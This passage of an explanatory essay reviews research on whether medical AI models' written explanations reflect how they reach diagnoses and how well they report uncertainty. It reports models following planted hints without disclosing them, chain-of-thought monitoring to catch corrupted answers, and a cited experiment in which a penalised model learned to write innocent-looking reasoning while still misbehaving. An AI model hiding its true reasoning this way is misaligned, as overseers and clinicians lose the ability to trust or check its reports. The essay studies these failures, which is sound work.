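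However, DiGeorge syndrome and the underactive gland are the model's own conclusions, not findings in the published example, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. If there was nothing to delete, the model may have received the same question twice and given two different answers.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

A model's answer to the same question can vary from run to run, so a tester has to repeat the original question and count how often the answer changes. Bolla and colleagues don't report this comparison, but in another measurement they asked each question ten times with the model's randomness switched on, and on average about 88% of the runs agreed. If they used the same setting for the deletions, chance alone could have changed about 12% of the answers, which is about half of the 23.3%.

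The score also rises with this kind of instability. A program that picked one of five options at random would change its answer after 80% of deletions and score 0.8, far above every model in the test.

Chance may also explain much of the paradox. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily whatever the tester does. Scores were lowest on questions that a model answered the same way nearly every time, and highest on questions where its answers varied. Either shortcuts or random variation could produce that pattern.

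### When several findings are each enough

Even a perfectly stable model can fail a deletion test while using every finding it cites. A simple program could diagnose breathless patients by adding up points: 3 for a recent operation, 3 for a swollen calf, 2 for a sudden start, 2 for clear lungs and 1 for low oxygen. It names pulmonary embolism if the total reaches 7. The woman with the new knee scores 11, and the program lists all five findings as its reasons. That explanation is faithful because the program counted all five, yet deleting any one of them leaves at least 8 points and the same diagnosis.

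| Deleted from the vignette | Points left | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | Embolism |
| Low oxygen | 10 | Embolism |
| Clear lungs | 9 | Embolism |
| Sudden start | 9 | Embolism |
| Swollen calf | 8 | Embolism |
| Operation | 8 | Embolism |
| Swollen calf and operation | 5 | Something else |

No single deletion changes the diagnosis, so the program scores 0 out of 5. Suppose a cruder program diagnosed embolism in every breathless patient who had had a recent operation, and then listed the same five findings. Deleting the operation would change its answer, so it would score 1 out of 5, higher than the first program, even though its explanation is misleading and the first program's is faithful.

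Real vignettes have the same property, because examiners usually supply several clues to the right answer. In one question that Afolabi and colleagues used, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells with large pockets full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. When the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. The hair and the blood cells were also still there, so a good doctor would have given the same answer.

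Models may also have redundant internal pathways. Barez and colleagues describe research on a "Hydra Effect", in which a second pathway takes over when researchers block the first.

Both research groups accept part of this objection. Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on the influence of the steps, and Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort their score. Both recommend deleting several items at once. Running each version many times would also help. A drop in embolism answers from 99 in 100 to 70 in 100 would show that the deleted finding mattered, even though the most common answer stayed the same.

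*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes another solution, for decisions about whether a patient can join a clinical trial. The system must list the conditions that would reverse its decision. The tester then changes all of them at once, and the score is the share of decisions that reverse. Redundant evidence can't explain a failure to reverse, because the system listed the changes that would be enough. A user could run the same test on a chatbot that diagnosed embolism by first asking what would make it drop the diagnosis. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may cite facts that support its present answer and still misjudge what would change that answer, so a score for one can't replace a score for the other.

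### Changing the case and the chain

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined models' reasoning as well as their answers, which avoids some of these problems. The researchers tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and generated about 364,000 responses. Some of their edits changed the question by altering the patient's age or sex, replacing "reports" with "does not report", or swapping "mild" and "severe". They then checked whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether its answer changed.

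Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still discussed acute mountain sickness in its reasoning and gave the same answer.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

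These results cover 10,615 edits and the 11 open models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters and were small even at release. They exclude the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers had not stored their reasoning. Depending on the model, 26% to 96% of edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

An unchanged answer was usually acceptable, so the 72.9% is weaker evidence than it seems that the written reasons didn't produce the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and Xu and colleagues count the original answer as still defensible for 98.5% of them. That figure includes many questions that at least one clinician called ambiguous, and in about a quarter of the sample the only edit was an added irrelevant sentence. One clinician rated only 55% of the edits as fully valid, and the other 37%. If a patient's new age has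 no bearing on the answer, a doctor might not mention it either. The mountain sickness example is more serious, because the model described a condition that was no longer in the question.

The 16.6% is more troubling. The researchers had switched off the models' randomness, so the edit itself probably changed these answers, but a reader could not have learned this from the reasoning. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one, a model rated a patient with apparent sepsis as non-urgent after a change to the patient's demographic details.

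The researchers also damaged the reasoning chains by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers and inserting irrelevant notes. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original. But accuracy can stay level while many answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out. Among the seven open models with chains long enough to cut, shortening the chain changed between 11% and 53% of answers. In Qwen2.5-14B it changed 17%, whereas harmless rewording changed almost none, so in that model, at least, the answers depended partly on the chain.

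A model that still has the question in its input can also solve the problem again after losing part of its written reasoning. The exam questions may have been too easy to need written reasoning, since nine of the open models answered them about as well, at the median, when told to skip it. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that models depend more on written steps when a problem is hard. The trap questions on which extended reasoning helped would test that view better.

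Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what does. They claim to have shown only that the chains are decorative, and the changed answers suggest that even this claim is too strong for some of the models.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Hints provide more direct evidence, because the tester knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to their 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%.

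GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. When the hint was wrong, Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but was just as likely to follow it in those cases as in the others. The study counted mentions by keyword search, which may have missed subtle acknowledgements, and the prompt allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning. The study also repeated Turpin's trick of always putting the right answer in position B. This had hardly any effect on these newer models, so a weakness in one generation of models need not persist in the next.

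Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. Any short explanation omits something, and the reasons it does give may still have influenced the answer. They tested three small models on general questions and found that many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts at the same question, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in the formatting or in hidden data.

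Their distinction is sound, but it is little help to someone who reads a single explanation. If a consultant's guess changed the model's answer from embolism to pneumonia, an explanation that lists only the woman's symptoms leaves out what her doctor needs to know.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading text on 8,627 questions. One was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of its replies to the assertion did not mention it. Of those replies, 61% had adopted the wrong answer, while others had rightly ignored the assertion.

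An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to a patient raised it by only 4. This matters in hospitals, where staff may copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it reads like established history.

They also found that misleading text can influence written reasoning without being mentioned in it. They took 40 chains in which a small DeepSeek model had adopted the wrong answer without acknowledging the misleading text, cut each chain at several points, and added the opening part to the same question with the misleading text removed. The model then finished the reasoning 30 times. The wrong answer became more likely as the researchers kept more of the chain, which should not have happened if the chain had no effect on the answer. The probability of the wrong answer typically passed 50% about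 a third of the way through the chain when the misleading text had been invented evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. The late rise may only mean that the model had nearly stated its conclusion by then. Still, the experiment suggests that a chain can help produce an answer without showing where the answer came from.

### What readers can tell from the text

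Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
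| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople trusted all three about equally. The GPT-5 answers that physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, and laypeople's trust in GPT-5's answers was almost unrelated to accuracy. With Gemini, laypeople did tend to trust the more accurate answers more. These patterns are tentative because there were only 30 answers per model and the raters agreed only moderately.

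None of the ratings measures faithfulness. The physicians judged whether the answers were logical, accurate, complete and safe, which they could judge from the text. An explanation written to fit a hint can be logical, complete and safe, but not accurate.

Access to the full chain of thought makes it easier to detect answers that misleading text has corrupted. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. When it read the chains of thought of an open OpenAI model and had a list of warning signs, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. When it read only the replies, it caught at most 32%. The researchers drew up the warning signs from the same data, so it would probably catch a smaller share of corrupted answers in new cases.

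### Why agreement is a weak sign of sound reasoning

A doctor without access to the chain might ask the model again, or ask a second model, and feel reassured if the answers match. Matching answers show that the diagnosis is stable but little about the reasons behind it. Models learn from much the same text and can share a shortcut, as those that attributed the cough to enalapril probably did.

Bolla and colleagues argue that models often agree for different reasons. Pairs of models in their test chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This figure is the number of concepts both models cited divided by the number at least one model cited, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or 11%.

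That measure seems too strict to support the claim. Two runs of the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, even though a program that compares meanings rated the explanations as broadly similar. Much of the apparent disagreement may come from wording, for instance if one list has "breathlessness" and the other "shortness of breath". To check whether two models agree on more than the diagnosis, a doctor would do better to read both explanations and see whether they rely on the same findings.

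### Current models and hidden reasoning

All the deletion, editing and hint tests in these audits used multiple-choice questions. Most of the models audited were small or dated by late 2026. The newest model in any published medical audit of faithfulness appears to be GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

Earlier results are a poor guide to what such an audit would find. Barez and colleagues cite research in which DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for suspicious reasoning during training, and the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. A newer model's explanations could therefore be more faithful than those of the models tested so far, or unfaithful in ways that are harder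 to detect.

When companies hide a model's raw chain of thought, it is difficult to tell whether the written reasons produced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues could test only the steps that the commercial models wrote in their replies. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, the two open models failed to mention the misleading text in 2% to 19% of their chains of thought and in 10% to 93% of their replies. Users of a closed model therefore get the replies, which are less informative than the chains of thought.

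### What unfaithfulness does to the reasoning view

A doctor can use a model's explanation as an argument about the patient or as information about how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but its argument about the patient may still be sound. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it from textbook medicine. This explanation is unfaithful, but it can still help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

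But the doctor has to check the argument. In the hint experiments, models wrote explanations for whichever answer the hint had led them to, so a model's ability to argue for embolism is not evidence of embolism. Only the facts and medical claims that the doctor can confirm count as evidence. The doctor must also look for what the argument omits, since a model that starts from its conclusion may select the findings that support it. Barez and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can lead doctors to trust a model too much and can hide systematic errors.

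An unfaithful explanation is less useful to a patient at home than to someone who can check the medical claims, because the patient has to take the argument on trust.

The reasoning view is harder to defend when it uses a flaw in an explanation to predict the model's later answers. For example, an explanation might include the false rule that clear lungs exclude pneumonia. If that rule produced the model's answer, the model will probably miss pneumonia in the next patient whose lungs sound clear. If the model reached its answer some other way, it may diagnose that patient correctly, and even a flawless explanation would be no better a guide to its later answers. The hospital would then have to test the model on cases like the new patient's, as the behavioural-test view recommends.

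### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful experiment would measure whether reading a model's explanation helps people predict its answer to a similar case. Clinicians would write pairs of open-ended vignettes that differ in one decisive fact, as in the *MamaBench* cases, so that the same diagnosis could not be correct for both. Doctors would read a current model's diagnosis of the first case and predict its diagnosis of the second. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would also read the model's explanation of its first diagnosis.

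If the explanations are faithful, doctors who read them should predict the model's answers better than doctors who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct, the researchers would need about 360 independent predictions in each group. They would also have to repeat the unchanged cases to find out how often the model's answers change by chance.

A developer could add a third group of doctors who read the raw chain of thought. If only that group predicted the model's answers for other patients well, the chain would contain useful information missing from the reply, and hospitals would have good reason to demand access to the chain. If neither text helped, doctors could still check the explanation as an argument but should stop using it to predict those answers.

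## What a model should say about its uncertainty

A doctor who cannot tell what led a model to its diagnosis could still use a reliable warning that the diagnosis may be wrong. The warning must appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. It should also include the reason for the uncertainty, because the doctor's next step depends on it.

### Three sources of doubt

A model may be uncertain about a diagnosis because the case lacks information that somebody could supply, because the findings fit several diseases, or because the model does not know enough medicine to interpret them. An honest answer about the woman with the swollen calf would mention all three.

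| Source of doubt | What an honest answer could include | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "The vignette gives no blood pressure or list of medicines. Low blood pressure would make this even more urgent." | A question or a quick examination |
| Competing diagnoses | "Embolism fits best, but a heart attack or a collapsed lung can also cause sudden breathlessness." | A CT scan, a heart tracing and a chest X-ray |
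| Gaps in the model's knowledge | "I am unsure how risky an anti-clotting drug is nine days after a knee replacement." | A guideline or her surgeon |

A single percentage combines different kinds of doubt, so a doctor who reads "80% confident" can't tell whether to ask the patient a question, order a scan or check a guideline.

More information does not always settle a diagnosis. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, had two psychiatrists read 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian hospital. When both thought a note contained enough information, they still chose the same detailed diagnosis only 80% of the time. If a model reported 99% confidence in such a diagnosis, that figure would imply more agreement than the two psychiatrists reached.

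A model probably has the most difficulty reporting gaps in its own medical knowledge. It can find facts missing from a vignette by comparing the vignette with a standard assessment, but it has no similar checklist for medicine it never learned.

### What calibration measures

Suppose a model gives ten diagnoses, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. It is badly calibrated, because its stated confidence is 30 points above its accuracy. The Brier score measures how costly such errors are. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average, so lower is better:

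(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33.

If the model had stated 60% each time, it would have scored

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.

A model that answered "50%" to everything would have scored 0.25, which is better than the overconfident model's 0.33. The difference between 0.33 and 0.24 is 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap.

A model that states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help the doctor choose which answers to check. If it instead stated 80% for five answers, four of which were right, and 40% for the other five, two of which were right, it would still be calibrated. Its Brier score would fall to 0.20, and the doctor would know to check the 40% answers first.

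Researchers measure this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Stating 60% every time gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while the mixture of 80% and 40% gives 0.71.

Judging a model's calibration takes a group of answers. If a model is 90% confident that the woman has an embolism and the scan shows pneumonia, the model may still be perfectly calibrated, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. If the scan shows an embolism, 90% may still have been far too high. If only six of ten answers given with 90% confidence are right, there is reason to suspect overconfidence, since a calibrated model would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time. But it would take about 300 answers to detect reliably that such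 answers are right 85% of the time rather than 90%.

The answers used to check a model's stated confidence also have to come from cases similar to the one being diagnosed. A model that is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence on examination questions may be overconfident about messages from patients at home.

### Three ways to obtain a number

The simplest way to get a confidence level is to ask the model for one. Developers can also look at token probabilities, the chances the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote the diagnosis. Another method is to run the case many times and count how often the model gives the same diagnosis.

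*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) measures a model's confidence in three ways on one message: "I have been having stomach pain, feeling nauseous, and I have a slight fever." The model answered appendicitis and rated its own confidence at 60. Of 15 generated answers, ten were appendicitis, or 67%. The model wrote the word in three pieces, "append", "icit" and "is", with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and nearly 1, which average 76%.

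That average is misleading because the last two pieces are almost certain to follow once the model has written "append". Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 31% chance that the model would write the whole word. The confidence in the same answer is therefore 31%, 60%, 67% or 76%, depending on the method, and none of these figures measures the patient's chance of having appendicitis.

"Next-word probability is not pre-test probability", as Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) put it in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. A model could word the same diagnosis as "pulmonary embolism", "PE" or "a clot in the lung", so the probability of any one wording would understate the model's total probability for the diagnosis.

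### Asking the model

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested each of six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups to get the expected calibration error.

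| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini was more accurate than Claude but more overconfident, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model's confidence is reliable. Average calibration error also varied by subject, from 0.041 on skin questions to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine.

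Some of this error is noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% for all of them would show an average error of about 0.024 by chance. The measure is a gap between two averages, so an error of 0.10 doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. An underconfident model that stated 80% and was right 90% of the time would also have an error of 0.10.

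### Token probabilities

In older models, the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer was a much better guide to whether that answer was right than the confidence it stated. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 licensing-examination questions. Every model typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, whether it was right or wrong. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for the probability of the chosen letter.

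GPT-4o did best on both measures. When the probability it gave its chosen letter was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. For stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. These results slightly overstate how well the cut-offs separate right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same questions.

The Brier scores show little of the difference between stated confidence and token probability. GPT-4o scored 0.10 for the first and 0.09 for the second. It was right 89% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.10 by stating 89% confidence on every question. By this measure, its stated confidence was hardly more informative than its overall accuracy.

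Token probabilities are unusually easy to use when the answer is a single letter, and an open-ended diagnosis has no equivalent. Many users also can't see these probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided them at the time. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which is about questions with medical images, cites evidence that training on human feedback makes token probabilities less reliable. It calls a model's stated confidence the most practical measure for everyday use, but poorly calibrated without further training.

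### Agreement across repeated runs

A model can give different answers to the same case, and how much they vary is evidence of how reliable its answer is. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, had a system work through 551 emergency admissions five times each, requesting examinations and tests as it went. Agreement among the five diagnoses predicted whether the system was right with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.792 for hedging words in its written reasoning and 0.747 for token probability. In the half of cases with the highest agreement, 98.9% of the diagnoses were right.

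Some apparent errors with high agreement were faults in the reference answer. In one case, the system and the radiologist both diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty tags on the bowel, and the system did so consistently. The record listed diverticulitis because the hospital's coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis.

Agreement across repeated runs can also screen out bad advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult cases together with the mistaken plans of a simulated inexperienced clinician. On average, the models repeated 32% of the suggestions that could have killed the patient. When the researchers kept only suggestions that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the figure fell to 5%. This filter would also discard a correct idea that appeared in only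 eight of the 20 runs.

Zhang and colleagues compared cases within one system, while *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* compared different models that read heart tracings and found that the most consistent was the least accurate. Both results can hold, because a model can be more consistent on the cases it gets right even if a less accurate model is more consistent overall.

The choice of cases matters more. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also measured confidence by agreement, on questions where models tend to follow a familiar pattern too rigidly. Leading models of the time, including o1, had low accuracy and were overconfident. Low agreement can warn of errors when a model's answers vary between diagnoses, but agreement stays high when a shortcut leads the model to the same wrong answer every time, as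 it did with enalapril and the cough.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

Five runs take five times as much computation as one, so researchers have looked for a measure of uncertainty that needs less. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, which gives a probability for every option at each step, such as each possible test or diagnosis, instead of writing text. A simple program then carries out the most probable option. On 546 emergency admissions, Decision2Care's confidence after one run had an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.827 to 0.870 for agreement among five runs of systems that write text.

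One Decision2Care patient had upper abdominal pain shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the system gave an 89% probability of an inflamed gallbladder and 5% of pulmonary embolism. The 89% made no sense, because the gallbladder had been removed. But the system kept ordering tests, and its probability for embolism, the correct diagnosis, rose to 45% after an abdominal CT scan and 96% after a chest CT scan.

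Bao and colleagues also tested whether confidence fell when the evidence got worse. With complete records, about half of the system's diagnoses had high enough confidence to be kept without review. Without the patient's history, 35% were kept, and 97.5% of those were right, although the system's overall accuracy had dropped from 86.5% to 59.4%. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, only 4% were kept, and 84% of those were right.

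This is good evidence that a system can detect missing information, at least in these diseases, but much weaker evidence about breathless patients. Of the 269 diagnoses the system kept in the main test, 130 were appendicitis, and it got all of those right. Only 15 of the 546 admissions were for pulmonary embolism.

### Changing a diagnosis by the right amount

Medical schools use the Script Concordance Test to examine how a candidate responds to new information. Each item gives a short case and a possible diagnosis, then adds a finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), where 0 means no change.

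A test item about the woman with the new knee might give pulmonary embolism as the proposed diagnosis and a raised D-dimer as the new finding. D-dimer normally rises after a major operation, so the result should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose six of ten experts choose 0 (no change) and four choose +1 (slightly more likely). In the usual scoring, an answer of 0 gets a full mark, +1 gets two thirds of a mark, and +2, which no expert chose, gets nothing.

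McCoy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 such items from ten sets of questions. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports results for ten models, 1,070 students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several question sets but scored below senior trainees and attending physicians. An earlier version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested four models, the best of which scored 63.6%, so adding newer models raised the top score by only about four points.

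The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Jiang and colleagues report that the models chose +2 and −2 too often and rarely chose 0, treating findings as decisive when the experts thought them minor or irrelevant. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible. But o3, which OpenAI trained that way, came first, so this can be only part of the explanation.

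One weakness of the test is that it scores models on agreement with a panel, even though a model's +2 may represent the same shift in probability as an expert's +1. Comparing probabilities with what patients turned out to have avoids this problem. In Bao and colleagues' test, the evidence that Decision2Care gathered changed its leading diagnosis from wrong to right in 23% of cases and from right to wrong in less than 1%. Decision2Care is a different kind of system, and most of its cases were common emergencies, but these figures show that a program can change its diagnosis sensibly when results arrive.

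Models also misreport how certain other people were. Jiang and colleagues cite a test on 1,200 clinical documents in which models kept the writer's level of certainty in fewer than half of cases. Some turned "possible" findings into definite ones, and others made definite findings vague. If a radiologist's "possible clot" becomes "clot" in a summary, the next reader can't tell that the radiologist was unsure.

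### Diagnosing before there is enough information

When a case lacks an important fact, a model can request it, decline to diagnose or answer anyway. Presacan and colleagues built Safe-Psych to test this choice, using the notes that the two psychiatrists had read. The psychiatrists had marked the earliest section of each note at which a diagnosis became reasonable, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. About 9% of the notes never contained enough information for a diagnosis.

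The researchers gave nine models the complete notes and told them to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes that lacked sufficient evidence, and the open model Gemma-3-27B did so for over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with sufficient evidence. Because these cases were much more common, it withheld a diagnosis that the notes supported for about half of all patients.

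In another version, the models saw one section at a time and the prompt asked only for a diagnosis. After the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 requested more information in over half of the cases where it should have, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Asking for a diagnosis encourages models to give one, so these figures describe their default behavior, which matters because many users will type only the closing question. Telling models that they could ask for more information or abstain led to fewer premature diagnoses but more missed ones.

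Diagnoses made too early were less accurate, as expected with less information. The rates for insufficient notes are uncertain because there were fewer than about a hundred such notes, and removing identifying details may have made some of them insufficient.

Training may work better than instructions. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without task-specific training recognised diagnostic uncertainty in hospital records with only 6% accuracy. Training it on the task raised this to 66%.

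In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated conversations between a doctor and patients with 33 kinds of headache and facial pain. Some transcripts covered all 40 relevant features, and others as few as eight. When given the full transcripts, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis on its list of possible diagnoses 97.5% of the time.

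GPT-5.2 listed about 5.3 diagnoses whether it had the full story or only a fifth of it. A careful doctor would consider more possibilities with less information. The researchers also asked the model whether the patient needed a brain scan or a lumbar puncture, and let it answer that it was inappropriate to decide. It chose that answer 5% of the time with full transcripts and 14% of the time with the sparsest ones.

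For emergencies that threaten life or sight, such as bleeding around the brain, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care in 7% of cases when given full transcripts and in 43% when given the sparsest ones. The smaller GPT-5-mini did so in 55% of cases with the sparsest transcripts.

The comparison is harsh on the models. For the question about urgency, they had to choose one of four levels of care and could not ask for more information. A doctor might also judge a headache harmless from a transcript that leaves out its sudden onset, but no doctors took the test. The percentages are also based on only about 40 emergencies at each level of information. Still, the models could have chosen urgent review whenever they were unsure. They seem to have treated symptoms nobody had asked about as absent.

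Mass General Brigham reported the same weakness with incomplete cases in early differential diagnoses. If a woman types only that she is breathless and anxious, a safe reply would ask about symptoms in her legs and recent operations, and tell her to seek urgent care in the meantime.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave. The 2025 versions rank the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI tells its models to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when mistakes could have serious consequences. On medical questions, they should help the user understand the options, keep disclaimers short and recommend a professional where appropriate.

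In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and counts needless caveats as a failure.

These are sensible aims, but OpenAI's ranking does not always suit medicine. The thrombosis answer about the woman with the swollen calf is a hedged wrong answer, but it would still get her the chest scan she needs, so it would be better for her than no answer.

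The documents also describe how models are intended to behave, and models do not always behave that way. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, and has found wide differences between leading models. The test covers general knowledge, so the same differences may not appear on clinical vignettes. A low rate of guessing does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would never guess.

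### When a caveat helps the reader

A model's false confidence can directly harm patients. A doctor who believes a diagnosis is 99% certain may cancel a scan, and a patient who believes it may stay at home instead of seeking care.

The harm from blanket caveats is harder to see. Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and ends every answer with "I may be wrong, so please see a doctor." Answers with the caveat are still right 80% of the time, so it has a Bayes factor of one and tells the reader nothing about whether a particular answer is right. If the model instead added a warning to half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, answers with the warning would be right 44% of the time and answers without it 88%. Readers would then have a reason to take the warning seriously. Routine disclaimers can also make it easy to miss the one sentence the woman needs, that she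 must get to a hospital.

Even when a model's caution is informative, it can delay correct diagnoses. Decision2Care sent 277 of its 546 diagnoses to a clinician for review, and 210 of those 277 were correct. That is a reasonable trade-off if a review takes two minutes, but a poor one if treatment has to wait until morning.

Little research has examined how readers respond to a model's statements of uncertainty. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions were less likely to rely too heavily on a model's answers when those answers included explicit statements of uncertainty. The effect was clearer for "I'm not sure, but" than for the impersonal "It's not clear, but".

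In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people estimated the probability that a cell was a "blast", an immature blood cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. Almost half of their initial estimates were extreme, at 10% or below or at 90% or above. Some people then saw an AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious, while others saw corrected probabilities or only the AI's verdict. Only those who saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, apparently because they copied the AI's caution. They became little or no better at telling blasts from other cells.

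This does not justify making models underconfident on purpose, because readers who were already cautious might become too hesitant to act. It does show that readers can misjudge how reliable an answer is even when the model's stated confidence is accurate, so developers need to test how people interpret that confidence as well as whether it is correct.

Users can help by stating their own doubts. Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's mistaken reasoning made many models less accurate. Three leading models regained that accuracy when told the clinician was unsure, and they still benefited from the clinician's reasoning when it was good. A doctor who types "I suspect pneumonia but I'm not confident" may therefore get a more independent opinion than one who types "this is pneumonia".

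### What an answer should disclose

The urgent action belongs at the top, before any discussion of doubt. After that, an answer to a clinical vignette should include:

- the leading diagnosis, the findings that support it, and the strongest alternative, with a test that would separate the two
- any missing fact that could change the diagnosis or its urgency, phrased as a question if the user can answer it
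- any step where the model's medical knowledge is doubtful, with a suggestion of where to check
- a level of confidence that relates to the decision at hand

For the woman with the swollen calf, the decision is whether to go straight to a scan, and the American guideline sets the threshold for that at a probability of 50%. An answer of "well above 50%" is therefore precise enough. Choosing between 88% and 93% would not change her care, and no model could justify that precision from the vignette.

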